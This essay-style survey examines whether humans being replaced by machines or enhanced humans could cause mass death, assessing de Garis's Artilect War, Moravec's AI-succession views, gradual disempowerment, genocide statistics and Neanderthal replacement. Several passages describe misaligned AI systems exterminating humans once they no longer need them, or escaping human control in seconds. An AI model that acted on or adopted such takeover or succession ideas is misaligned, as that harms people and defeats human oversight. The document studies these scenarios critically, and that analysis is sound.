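# Could replacement by machines lead to mass death? Scenarios and historical comparisons

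## What is being asked, and the ways a population can be displaced

Replacement by machines means that AI systems and people closely joined to them take over the work, wealth and institutions that ordinary biological humans now run. Writers have speculated about this still mostly hypothetical process since the 1860s. Some expect a long and comfortable retirement for humans. Others expect war, starvation, or a population that dwindles because too few children are born. No such transition has run its course, so the evidence consists of predictions, formal models, early signs in present-day politics and economics, and what happened to earlier populations when newcomers or new machines took their place.

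The end state in question is a machine-dominated hybrid society, made up of biological humans, enhanced humans and AI systems, in which the machines do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Enhanced humans are people with abilities well above the ordinary range because of implants, genetic changes or close coupling to AI. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes hybrids that are living bodies joined to machines from those that consist of living beings interacting with artificial ones. A machine-dominated society would contain both kinds, as well as organisations. *A World of Views* (2014) describes society as a network of agents that range from mildly augmented humans through cyborgs and self-driving cars to corporations and whole cities.

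The people and firms that own the machines belong in a separate category. A worker can lose a job to something more efficient, as the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *The Age of Robots* (1993), but an owner remains an owner until he sells. Two biological humans with identical bodies and talents would therefore have very different prospects if only one held shares in the robot industries. Owners also don't have to be human in any practical sense. The law already lets corporations hold property and make contracts, and Moravec expected some corporations to end up with no people in them.

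The border between enhanced humans and AI systems is also blurry. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, until the patient wakes in a machine. His answer to what such a person would be was partly legal, in that anyone who went that far would have to give up the vote, a subsidised income and the right to live on Earth.

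### Where the idea comes from

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, applied the new theory of natural selection to machinery. Butler concluded that humans were building their own successors and would become to them what the horse and the dog are to man. He said in 1901 that the letter was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes the novel's machines as something like parasites, which multiply by exploiting their makers' taste for material comfort. In May 1872 Butler wrote to Charles Darwin that the takeover theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had developed it for fun.

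In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal seriously considered a future in which humanity splits, and gave it about even odds. A technical class of perhaps ten per cent would mechanise its bodies and leave the others behind. If the world had no room for both, the altered beings would reduce the numbers of the rest, but if space travel came in time, Earth might instead become a "human zoo".

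In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote, with no sign of regret, of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". This is close to what people now call AI succession, the view that AI should inherit the world from humanity even if humans die out. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, responded with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy compared a passage by Moravec with one by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, and was dismayed to find that Moravec's forecast supported Kaczynski's.

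### Losing influence, losing a livelihood, dying

Much of the writing on this subject mixes up three outcomes. A population may lose any real say in how its society develops. It may be displaced, losing its land, livelihood or position to newcomers, with or without killing. Or its members may die. These outcomes often occur together, but each can happen without the others. Home workers lost their livelihoods to the first factories, but later generations of workers, according to Moravec, got shorter hours and better pay from the same machines.

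Loss of influence is the hardest of the three to see as it happens. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future, and describes how people could lose it through many small delegations, most of them individually sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the process its usual name. It distinguishes a relative form, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Only the absolute form directly threatens lives.

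Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, turn the distinction into a rule about evidence. They take a hazardous AI-driven process F and give each possible end point its own conditional probability. For extinction,

P(extinction | F) = 1 − Q_bio,

where Q_bio is the chance that humanity avoids extinction given F. The chance that people keep or recover their influence, Q_agency, is a separate number. A forecaster could put Q_agency at 0.1 and Q_bio at 0.99 without contradiction, since a large and healthy population may be powerless for good. Somebody who has shown that humans will probably lose control has therefore not yet shown that they will die, and owes a further argument for that.

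The scheme's end points are extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. A disaster that killed three billion people would count as none of these if the survivors could rebuild and govern themselves, so mass death has to be tracked separately.

### How a population shrinks

Leaving space colonies aside, the number of humans changes only through births and deaths. Deaths rise if somebody kills people, or if people cannot get food, shelter and other necessities; births can fall with no rise in deaths at all. That gives three routes, and the passages in Joy's essay happen to illustrate them all:

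- Killing: Kaczynski imagines a small elite that controls the machines, regards everyone else as a useless burden and exterminates them.
- Deprivation: Moravec imagines robot industries that compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans can no longer afford to live.
- Fewer births: Kaczynski's elite, if it is humane, uses propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the masses die out.

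Killing on this scale, which at its extreme is omnicide (the killing of all or almost all humans), requires a decision by someone or something, while deprivation does not. In Moravec's market, every firm is simply buying its inputs, and people starve even though the economy may be producing more than ever. Moravec did think that governments could tax the robots and support human populations in style, perhaps for a long while, so whether people starve this way depends almost entirely on who has a claim to the output rather than on how much there is.

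A fall in births shrinks a population much more slowly. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become about eight million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries, without anyone dying early. This would not be mass death, though if it continued long enough the population would still disappear. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends a good deal on whether the people concerned chose it.

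### Who would be fighting whom

Violence could break out along three different lines, and a measure that calms one of them may do nothing for the others.

Humans might fight each other over building superior machines or over becoming machines themselves. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war over building them, the Artilect War. Moravec foresaw conflict on a smaller scale. He thought that if the law forbade people to turn themselves into robots, some would do it in secret, and "very ugly confrontations" could follow when others found out.

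Owners or states might turn on people they no longer need. Kaczynski's elite is a crude, speculative version of this scenario, but there is statistical work on a related question. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when a group in conflict resorts to mass killing, and tests the model on data for countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts the most killing where natural resources yield large rents (income from owning the resource, beyond the cost of extracting it), society is polarised, institutions constrain how the groups can share the rents, and labour productivity is low. The working-paper version counts about fifty episodes of large-scale killing and forced displacement since the Second World War, usually carefully planned and unconnected to military aims. When wealth comes from natural resources, killing rivals removes their claim to a share of it,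 and the killers lose little from the loss of their labour. A fully automated economy would be similar in this respect, because it could produce wealth without most people's labour.

But oil states have not all treated their people the same way. Moravec's favourite example of life after work was the Gulf monarchies, where oil money and foreign labour played the role of automation. Within a generation, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates gave their citizens free health care, education and undemanding jobs. This is one roboticist's impression from 1993, and it mostly leaves out the foreigners who did the work. Still, it shows that rulers who do not need their people's labour sometimes support them anyway. Something besides economic need must explain why resource rents go with massacre in one country and pay for pensions in another.

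The remaining dividing line is between humans and AI systems. Discussions usually assume that the machines attack, typically because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers or users do not want. Humans could also strike first. Butler's letter, written when the machines in question were steam engines, ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine.

One kind of conflict can lead to another. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Critch and Tsimerman, people who accept rule by AI fight a global war against people who reject it. The survivors live pleasantly under the AI systems until the systems have built an economy that can run without people, and then the systems exterminate them.

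### What a historical comparison can and cannot show

Past cases can show that people have starved or been spared for the reasons a theory gives. One displaced people that survived on decent terms is enough to refute the claim that stronger newcomers always destroy weaker residents, and one that perished is enough to refute the claim that things always work out. But the cases cannot establish how likely each outcome is, because there are too few of them, they differ in too many ways at once, and writers tend to pick the ones that suit their conclusion.

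Biological analogies are especially easy to choose selectively. Moravec, in the passage Joy quotes, recalls how North American mammals crossed the new land bridge at Panama and wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expects superior robots to affect humans in the same way in a completely free market. Bernal also used biology, noting that "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". Both analogies are reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions. The marsupial analogy also leaves out the human ability to vote and levy taxes, which Moravec concedes matters. Butler told Darwin that he meant the machine chapters of *Erewhon* to show how plausible an absurd proposition can be made to look, and that his target was a theologian's famous book of arguments from analogy.

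Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most murderous regimes relied on people to work, fight and administer, which left people some influence and tended to bring down systems that failed to keep them alive. If AI removes that reliance, history may contain no comparable case. Past cases can still be useful, but it is worth checking whether people in a reassuring case survived because somebody still needed them.

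The same five questions apply to each case. Did anyone still need the displaced group? Could it fight back? Did it have rights that someone would enforce? Did the newcomers want the same resources? How fast did the change happen?

The oldest of these considerations is whether the machines need people. In Butler's letter, machines treat humans kindly because they depend on humans for fuel, repairs and offspring, but Butler concedes that this could end once machines can reproduce by themselves. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", also depend on humans to reproduce. As Taylor and Dorin recount, the besieged humans have only the secret formula for making robots left to bargain with.

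That formula is also an example of leverage, meaning a weaker party's ability to secure tolerable terms from a stronger one by withholding something or doing harm. A group that nobody needs may still have leverage if it can do enough damage. But a group can lose its leverage without noticing. Kaczynski describes people so dependent on machines that switching them off would be suicide, and Bernal's unaltered majority realizes what has happened only when it is too late to act.

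Rights could protect people who have lost their leverage, provided those rights hold. Moravec's scheme for a comfortable human retirement rests on them. Humans keep the vote, deny it to robots, tax the automated companies and write obedience to the law into the companies' software. The weak point is enforcement. If the stronger party can later break its promises without penalty, the two sides face a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both but fails because the stronger party can't be trusted to keep it.

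Whether the newcomers want the same resources may matter more than whether they are hostile. Moravec and Bernal both hoped that the machines, or the altered humans, would go into space and leave the Earth to everyone else. Moravec also saw the flaw in this. In a prediction archived by Elon University, he describes a bankrupt company's abandoned space division turning into "superintelligent wildlife" that converts all local material into more machines.

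Replacement by machines could be dangerous whether it happens quickly or slowly. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, expect AI to change the job market faster than earlier waves of automation did, leaving less time to retrain people, because software can be copied without limit and distributed at once. Yet they also find a gradual takeover more plausible than a sudden one. In a gradual takeover, people might not notice they are losing control until they depend on machines for almost everything, and resistance may never seem urgent.

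## De Garis's prediction of a war over building superior machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who designed artificial brains, predicts that supporters and opponents of building superior machines will go to war late in the twenty-first century and that billions will die. He expects people to notice the rise of the machines early and fight one another over it, so the war could happen without any machine attacking anyone. He set out his argument step by step in *The Artilect War*, a short paper from 2008, when he worked at Xiamen University in China. He had published a book with the same title in 2005, and his 2001 draft of the book covers much that the paper leaves out.

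De Garis uses "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine with godlike intelligence. He estimates how far such a machine could surpass people by comparing its hardware with the brain. The human brain has about 10^15 connections between nerve cells, each carrying perhaps ten bits a second, for a total of 10^16 bits a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom, and could switch each atom in a quadrillionth of a second, would process about 10^40 bits a second. He expected chips to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but they are still far from it. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis admitted that speed isn't the same as intelligence, though he thought neuroscience would eventually supply what was missing.

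### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

Cosmists want to build artilects, and some of the reasons de Garis gives for this are close to religious. A human life of 80 years looks trivial beside a universe billions of years old, and creating a higher form of being would give people who reject the old religions something to worship. He also describes pressures that will keep development going. He argues that curiosity is part of human nature, that the robot industry will be the largest in the world, and that neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry can risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

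Terrans oppose building artilects because nobody can rule out that the machines will one day see humans as pests. De Garis expects engineers to make artilects by a kind of artificial evolution, altering a design at random, testing it and keeping whatever works. Because the builders would not understand the artilects they made, Terrans would dismiss any risk estimate Cosmists offered. They would also resent Cosmists for risking everyone's lives. In the draft, they add that billions of people living in fear of the machines would be reason enough for a ban, whether or not the fear is justified.

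Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

De Garis called himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that losing the human species would be a smaller tragedy than never building artilects, a view close to support for AI succession. He also said he lay awake worrying about his grandchildren.

### From household robots to a first strike

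In de Garis's scenario, the conflict begins with people buying household robots that talk and understand better every year. Owners start to wonder where this will stop. The argument spreads from specialists to the public, and political parties form around the three positions. As the machines approach human intelligence, alarm turns into panic, and people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories.

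By now the Terrans believe they must act before artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist, because ordinary humans would lose any fight against them. They seize control of the world government that de Garis thinks will probably exist by mid-century, and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, strike back at once.

In the 2001 draft, a longer series of events leads to war. An accident turns the public against the machines, perhaps when a household robot poisons its owners or robot soldiers get out of control. Governments ban machines above a certain level of intelligence. Countries that live off robot exports, such as Japan, may hold out for a while but eventually give in, and the Cosmists go underground. A few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, posing as miners, and develop weapons such as plagues of microscopic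 machines that destroy human brains. War begins when Earth finds out. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) summarised a magazine interview in which de Garis gave an earlier version, with the Cosmists fleeing into space and the Terrans pursuing them. Finney pointed out that Moravec expected a calmer start, with the machines in space leaving Earth alone for some time.

The details affect who would fight the war, although De Garis says they hardly matter because so many routes lead to it. In the draft, nearly every government ends up on the Terran side, but his argument about robot soldiers implies that the strongest governments would build artilects as fast as they can. If he is right about the arms race, the Terrans would have to overthrow the best-armed states in the world before they could purge anybody. In that case, a war between rival states seems at least as likely as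 a war between people with opposing philosophies.

The first strike is also harder to justify than he suggests. Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of people. Suppose they care only about the number of deaths, and suppose a strike would certainly stop the artilects. Striking then saves lives on average if

p × N > D,

where p is the chance that artilects would otherwise exterminate humanity, N is the number of people alive and D is the number the strike would kill. With eight billion people alive and four million deaths, a chance of 1 in 2,000 is enough. But if the Cosmists can retaliate, and the war kills four billion, the chance has to be better than one in two. The weapons that would make this war so deadly are therefore a strong reason not to start it. De Garis himself compares the stand-off to the nuclear balance between the United States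 and the Soviet Union, which never fought each other directly.

His war would therefore happen only if Terrans underestimated their enemy or would accept almost any loss to prevent extinction. Such people are easy to imagine. Someone who also counted all future generations would put N far above eight billion, and might then accept even a war that killed half of humanity. The belief that time is running out, a familiar cause of war in bargaining theory, would also make Terrans more willing to fight.

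### Why Cyborgs would bring the war closer

Humans could apparently avoid such a war by becoming machines themselves, which would leave no other side to fight. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this merger. As Geraci explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Kurzweil expects machines to overtake human intelligence at about the time it becomes possible to copy a human mind into a machine, so people would share in the new intelligence.

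Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor at the University of Reading, took the danger from machines at least as seriously as de Garis did, though he is sometimes grouped with de Garis's critics. His remedy, in the words of Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), was that "we better start becoming more like them". According to Geraci, Warwick wanted people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

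De Garis thought this naive because it would work only if everybody changed at the same rate, and he expected millions or perhaps billions to refuse. Those people would not see a Cyborg as a compromise. By his figures, a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would process 10^39 bits a second, so the original brain would do about one part in 10^23 of the processing. In an interview with Vice, he said that a newborn with a grain of this material in its brain would no longer be human. The implant could also be invisible from outside, so Terrans would never know whether a stranger was a Cyborg. They would take every new Cyborg as a sign that they had less time left to strike.

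Much depends on how large the first enhancements are. De Garis's Cyborg goes from human to vastly superhuman in a single injection, but he also counts anyone with a pacemaker as a Cyborg, and nobody fears those people. He expects parents to accept genetic changes that prevent disease and then, as they get used to the idea, changes that make their children taller or cleverer. If enhancement continued this gradually, there would be people at every point between human and vastly superhuman, and it would be hard to say who the enemy was. That supports Kurzweil's case, but de Garis's objection still holds for people who can't afford to join the merger or don't want to.

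### The forecast of billions of deaths

De Garis bases his death toll on a graph that rises from 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and billions in the Artilect War. He calls this last toll "gigadeath" and regards it as normal for any major war in the late twenty-first century.

The result depends heavily on how one extrapolates the death toll. If the toll of a major war rises by the same number of deaths each year, de Garis's figures lead to only about 160 million deaths in 2090. To reach billions, the toll has to grow by a constant percentage. A rise from 1 million around 1810 to 75 million around 1942, the middle of his range for the Second World War, means doubling about every 21 years. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill between nine and ten billion people. The low and high ends of his range give 4 billion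 and 17 billion, though the world's population will probably never reach 17 billion.

The graph also includes only three past wars, and the choice of wars matters. It leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–1864), which historians usually think killed 20 million people or more. With it included, the worst wars of the 1850s and the 1910s would look about equally deadly. The graph also shows nothing between 1945 and the predicted war. In the 2001 essay, de Garis extrapolated instead from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century, a number he had raised to 300 million by 2008. Either number is a total for a single century, so it can't show a trend.

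Adjusting for population does not get rid of the rise between his three wars. About a billion people were alive in 1800, so on his figures the share killed went from around 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent and then to 3 per cent or so. The rise disappears when one looks further back. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected estimates for 565 conflicts since the first century, including these:

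| Conflict | Deaths (middle estimate) | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5% |
| First World War | 15 million | 1.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2.3 billion | 3% |

Older death tolls are unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the An Lushan toll could be ten times too high, because it comes from tax records and the rebellion may have left fewer officials to do the counting. Even so, only a very selective reading of the record would show a steady climb towards billions of deaths.

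The psychologist Steven Pinker saw the opposite trend. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he measured past wars against the population of their time and argued that violence has declined over the long run. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed the decline of war in *Only the Dead* (2019), and Cirillo and Taleb reject it on statistical grounds. Wars that killed at least five million people have come 93 years apart on average, and the gaps vary so much that a few quiet decades don't show a decline. In their view the data show no trend in either direction, which counts against de Garis's rising line as much as against Pinker's claim.

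Their method does give a better way to think about gigadeath. War deaths have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that a handful of enormous events dominate the total. When Cirillo and Taleb fitted a standard curve to this tail, the average toll came out as infinite, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. So they first stretched the scale with the function

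φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y) / (H − L)),

where Y is a war's toll, L is the smallest toll they include and H is the world's population. As Y approaches H, φ(Y) goes to infinity. They could therefore fit the curve on the stretched scale and convert the answer back. With all tolls scaled up to the population of 2015, the wars above 145,000 deaths killed 17.7 million people each on average, but the corrected average is 36.9 million. The historical record makes war look less dangerous than it is, because the very worst wars are so rare that most of them haven't happened yet.

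On the fitted curve, a war ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. Of the wars that would kill at least 50 million people when scaled to the 2015 population, about one in seven would kill more than a billion. Wars above the 50 million threshold have come 104 years apart on average. If the pattern continued, there would be roughly a 7 per cent chance of a billion-death war between 2050 and 2100, whatever the cause. This estimate is crude because it relies on doubtful figures from ancient China and makes no allowance for new weapons. Cirillo and Taleb also stress that a war can now reach everyone on Earth, which no Roman war could. A 7 per cent chance is alarming, but it is far below the near certainty with which de Garis predicts his war.

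### The audience votes

At the end of his talks, de Garis used to ask the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe it out. The votes usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, and concluded that such an even division would make the conflict especially bitter.

The votes can't support that. People who come to hear a brain builder talk about godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity, and they voted just after hearing him make the case. He gives no dates, places or numbers of voters. His question allowed only yes or no, although he noticed that most people were, like him, deeply torn. Voting for a side in a lecture hall also doesn't show that someone would kill for it. He doesn't seem to have relied on the votes himself, because in the draft he guesses that most people will side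 with the Terrans once the choice becomes real.

### Which steps need artilects, and which need only fear

Critics at the time mostly attacked the idea that machines would take over. Chris Malcolm collected counter-arguments in *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000) because he thought the takeover arguments were silly and was surprised that so many well-educated people believed them. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000), Blay Whitby accepted that a takeover was possible in principle but denied that it was inevitable. He argued that intelligence alone does not bring power, since the cleverest people don't rule human societies, and that nobody had explained why machines would want to dominate humans.

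These are good objections to Warwick, who expected superior intelligence to bring machines to power. De Garis is harder to refute with them, because his war is between humans. The Terrans only have to believe that artilects might kill people, and Malcolm's surprise suggests that many people could believe it. Whitby's point about power does apply to the Cosmists, though. De Garis assumes that a small group including some of the best minds on the planet could hold off everyone else, but intelligence has rarely been enough for that.

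Most of the steps he predicts could happen without artilects. People can form parties, sabotage factories and demand bans as soon as they think such machines are coming, and the attacks on AI companies in 2026 happened before any artilect existed. A purge would need only a government that shared the fear. Cyborgs could cause panic if their implants worked fairly well, or even if people merely thought they did. The billions of deaths would come from weapons, and nuclear weapons could do much of that killing without artilects. Only the extermination of humanity by artilects, which the Terrans go to war to prevent, requires artilects to exist.

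The prediction depends largely on how frightened people become, and de Garis treats this fear as nearly automatic. He thinks humans probably evolved to fear whatever is suddenly unfamiliar. Geraci's account of Japan makes it look doubtful that the fear is so automatic. When Japanese factories brought in their early industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers gave them flowers. Geraci connects this welcome with religious traditions in which objects, including machines, can have a spirit.

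Geraci sees religious influence in de Garis's own thinking too. He places de Garis within "Apocalyptic AI", whose proponents reject the Jewish and Christian God but keep the old apocalyptic pattern of inevitable upheaval followed by immortal beings. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with de Garis's suggestion that the rise of the artilect may be built into the laws of physics, since he offers very little evidence for it.

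De Garis also recognised that fear can fade, writing in the draft that people are "incredibly adaptable" and get used to a constant threat. He thought the machines would improve too quickly for anyone to stay calm for long. But his prediction also depends on them not improving too quickly, because the war would take decades to prepare. He assumed that researchers would need that long to work out the human brain piece by piece, but admitted he might be wrong. If machines suddenly surpassed human intelligence, he wrote, they could escape human control in seconds, and the Terrans would have no time to organise, let alone strike first.

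## Enhanced and unenhanced humans, and the Neanderthal comparison

De Garis's Cyborgs frighten people because they are turning into machines, but genetically improved humans might frighten people just as much. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argued that genetic engineering could split humanity into two types, one of which would then be likely to enslave or slaughter the other.

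The three legal scholars wrote five years after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. They argued that once cloning worked in humans, somebody would try to alter the copied genes to make a "better" child. If that succeeded, parents would buy advantages for their children, and humanity would divide, as the biologist Lee Silver had predicted, into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". The improved humans would probably see the others as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might expect this and kill the improved humans first. Annas and colleagues concluded that such genetic experiments are potential weapons of mass destruction.

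They also thought that human rights rest on everyone belonging to a single species, so a second species would weaken the grounds for objecting to slavery or murder. They called equal access to the improvements "pie in the sky" in a world where, by their figures, fewer than one person in ten could get modern medical care.

The argument for striking first at enhanced humans is the same one de Garis's Terrans make, but it is weaker here because the first enhanced humans would be babies. Ordinary parents would raise them, and none could threaten anyone for nearly twenty years. This would not guarantee their safety, since people have massacred their neighbours' children before, but it would give a frightened society plenty of time to try something other than killing them.

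### The proposed treaty

Annas and colleagues drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Article 1 would oblige countries to ban anyone from starting a pregnancy with embryos, eggs or sperm that carry a deliberate, inheritable genetic change. Article 2 would ban cloning by the method that produced Dolly. The remaining articles cover oversight of fertility clinics, set up a body to run the treaty, and bar countries that sign from exempting themselves from parts of it. Annas and colleagues also wanted to make starting either kind of pregnancy an international crime. They reasoned that a ban would shift the burden of proof, because anyone who wanted to go ahead would first have to get the law changed.

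They cite an opponent, Gregory Stock, who thought such a treaty unenforceable because every country would gain by breaking it and capturing the market. The United Nations debated a separate French and German proposal for a treaty against human cloning, but it never adopted a treaty whose enforcement could be tested. In November 2003 its legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*. In February 2005 the committee settled for a non-binding declaration, which one diplomat called intentionally ambiguous in McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning*.

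Even a working treaty would not have covered most of the present question. Article 1 would not apply to a brain implant, for example, because the patient's children do not inherit it.

### Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answered that every society already contains groups that could kill or enslave other groups. For example, the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle attack the shortest tenth. Laws and the institutions that enforce them prevent this, and they have never required everyone to be equally strong or clever. Bostrom also doubted that enhancement would produce two species. He expected a continuum of people with different modifications, overlapping with people who had none.

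The height example shows that being able to exterminate a group is not a reason to do it. It shows less about how enhanced people might behave, because height is a poor basis for a political movement. Tall people don't live in separate districts, marry mainly each other or have leaders who speak for them, whereas rich families who bought the same enhancements might do all three.

Bostrom also makes an exception for a being so capable that it could take over the planet alone or with a few others. He accepts that somebody might one day create or become such a being, and says its creator would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations. His confidence in laws and institutions therefore applies only to modest enhancement, and gives little reassurance about de Garis's Cyborg, who becomes vastly superhuman in one step.

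### Whether enhanced people would count for more

Annas and colleagues feared that enhanced people would wrongly look down on everyone else. Some philosophers have asked whether enhanced people might in fact have higher moral status, meaning that they would count for more in their own right than others do.

Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhancement could not raise anyone above the status of a person. In his account, personhood is a threshold. A being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account has that status in full, and reasoning better does not raise it. Wilson (2007) had reached a similar conclusion in *Transhumanism and Moral Equality*, arguing that anyone who counts as a person now will still count as one after others have been enhanced, and that the enhanced will not count as more than equals.

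Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, disagreed. He compared personhood to the intermediate class at a language school. Small differences between students don't matter within the class, but a large enough improvement moves a student up to the advanced class. The range of ability among living humans may be too small to reveal a higher threshold. Philosophers commonly recognise at least three levels of moral status, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons, and Agar thought it unlikely that persons were the highest level possible. If the next level depends on a kind of reasoning that humans can't do, we should expect humans to be unable to describe it.

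Three levels are a weak basis for extrapolation, and members of the top level drew up the list. To address this, Agar proposes deferring to the judgement of sincere beings with better minds, but those beings would have an obvious stake in the answer.

Agar assumes that "post-persons", his term for beings of higher status, never abuse their power and treat ordinary people as they deserve. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few lives in an extreme emergency, for instance by sending workers to their deaths to stop a reactor destroying a town. Agar adds what he calls supreme opportunities, in which the sacrifice brings a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Humans don't allow other humans to be sacrificed for such benefits, but they routinely sacrifice animals for them, as when researchers give monkeys painful and lethal diseases to find treatments for people. Post-persons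 might use ordinary humans in the same way, and we would make especially good experimental subjects because we are closely related to them. The benefits would reach us last, just as no hospital would put a monkey ahead of a human patient for a new Parkinson's drug. Agar concludes that we should avoid creating such beings, since nobody has a duty to bring them into existence.

People could also lose their political rights without losing their lives. Adults exclude children from voting and run institutions that some cognitively disabled people can't follow. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises the possibility that much more capable beings would be equally entitled to build a political system too complicated for ordinary adults to follow.

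The risk of mass death depends less on who is right about moral status than on what enhanced people believe and whether they can act on it. The victims of past genocides had the full status of persons and were killed anyway. If Buchanan and Wilson are right, it would be murder for enhanced people to kill unenhanced people, but that alone would not prevent the killing. Agar's theory could do harm even if it is false, because it would give a ruling group a respectable reason to treat other people as laboratory animals.

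### What predicts genocide

Research on actual mass killing gives only partial support to the idea that difference leads to slaughter. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five of them led to genocide or to the mass murder of political opponents, and she looked for what set those apart. The ethnic diversity of the country had no effect. Six other things raised the odds:

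| Risk factor | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 |
| An earlier genocide in the same country | 3.4 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 |
| Ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
| Ruling elite with an ideology that justifies persecuting some category of people | 2.6 |
| A history of severe political upheaval | 1.7 |

A country in crisis with none of these had a 2.8 per cent chance of genocide. Suppose that an enhanced minority ran such a country and that it behaved like an ethnic minority in power. The chance would be about 7 per cent. If the country were also an autocracy, and its rulers believed that unenhanced people were inferior, multiplying the odds gives

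0.029 × 2.6 × 3.5 × 2.6 ≈ 0.7,

or a chance of roughly 40 per cent. Most of the danger in this example comes from the form of government and the ideology, which can change even if the biological gap does not.

These figures are rough. The evidence on minority elites was among the weakest in the model, and *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) found, with ten more years of data, that the model gave no usable forecast without adjustment. Many diverse countries are peaceful, but ethnic conflict matters more than the result on diversity might suggest. Of the 37 mass killings on Harff's full list, 24 coincided with ethnic wars.

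Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, puts even less weight on hatred between groups. He studied twentieth-century mass killings of at least 50,000 people within five years and found that a small group of powerful leaders usually starts them as a strategy for keeping power or solving a political problem. Much of the population may take no active part. A reviewer in *The Wilson Quarterly* objects that this explanation neglects where the leaders' goals come from. The Nazis planned the death camps rationally, but to serve an irrational wish for a Europe without Jews.

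Annas and colleagues imagined two populations growing afraid of each other, but if Valentino is broadly right, the usual danger is a few people who control an army and see some advantage in a massacre. That would also be a problem for Bostrom, because the laws and institutions he relies on belong to the state, and the state or its agents have done most of the killing in Harff's cases. This partly follows from Harff's definition, which includes only killings that a government or a rival authority directs or condones.

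Even if people were enhanced to many different degrees, that would not necessarily prevent such killing either, because a government can divide people into two groups by law, however much the groups overlap. Harff notes that the Nazis still identified people as Jews after they had converted to Christianity.

### How the Neanderthals disappeared

The best-known example of one kind of human replacing another is modern humans replacing Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. Modern humans spread out of Africa and had settled in parts of Europe by about 47,000 years ago. The Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago. The two overlapped in Europe for at least a few thousand years, though probably for much less time in any one place.

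Modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together. People with ancestry outside Africa get about 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, mostly from interbreeding about 50,000 to 43,000 years ago. Most Africans have less Neanderthal DNA.

Replacement did not require a massacre. Suppose that Neanderthals and modern humans lived on the same food, so that the land could support only a fixed total of both, and that Neanderthals raised slightly fewer children to adulthood. If their disadvantage in each generation is s, then after t generations

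N(t) / M(t) = N(0) / M(0) × (1 − s)^t,

where N is the number of Neanderthals and M the number of modern humans. Starting from equal numbers, and with 25 years to a generation, the time until only one Neanderthal is left for every thousand modern humans is:

| Neanderthal disadvantage per generation | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
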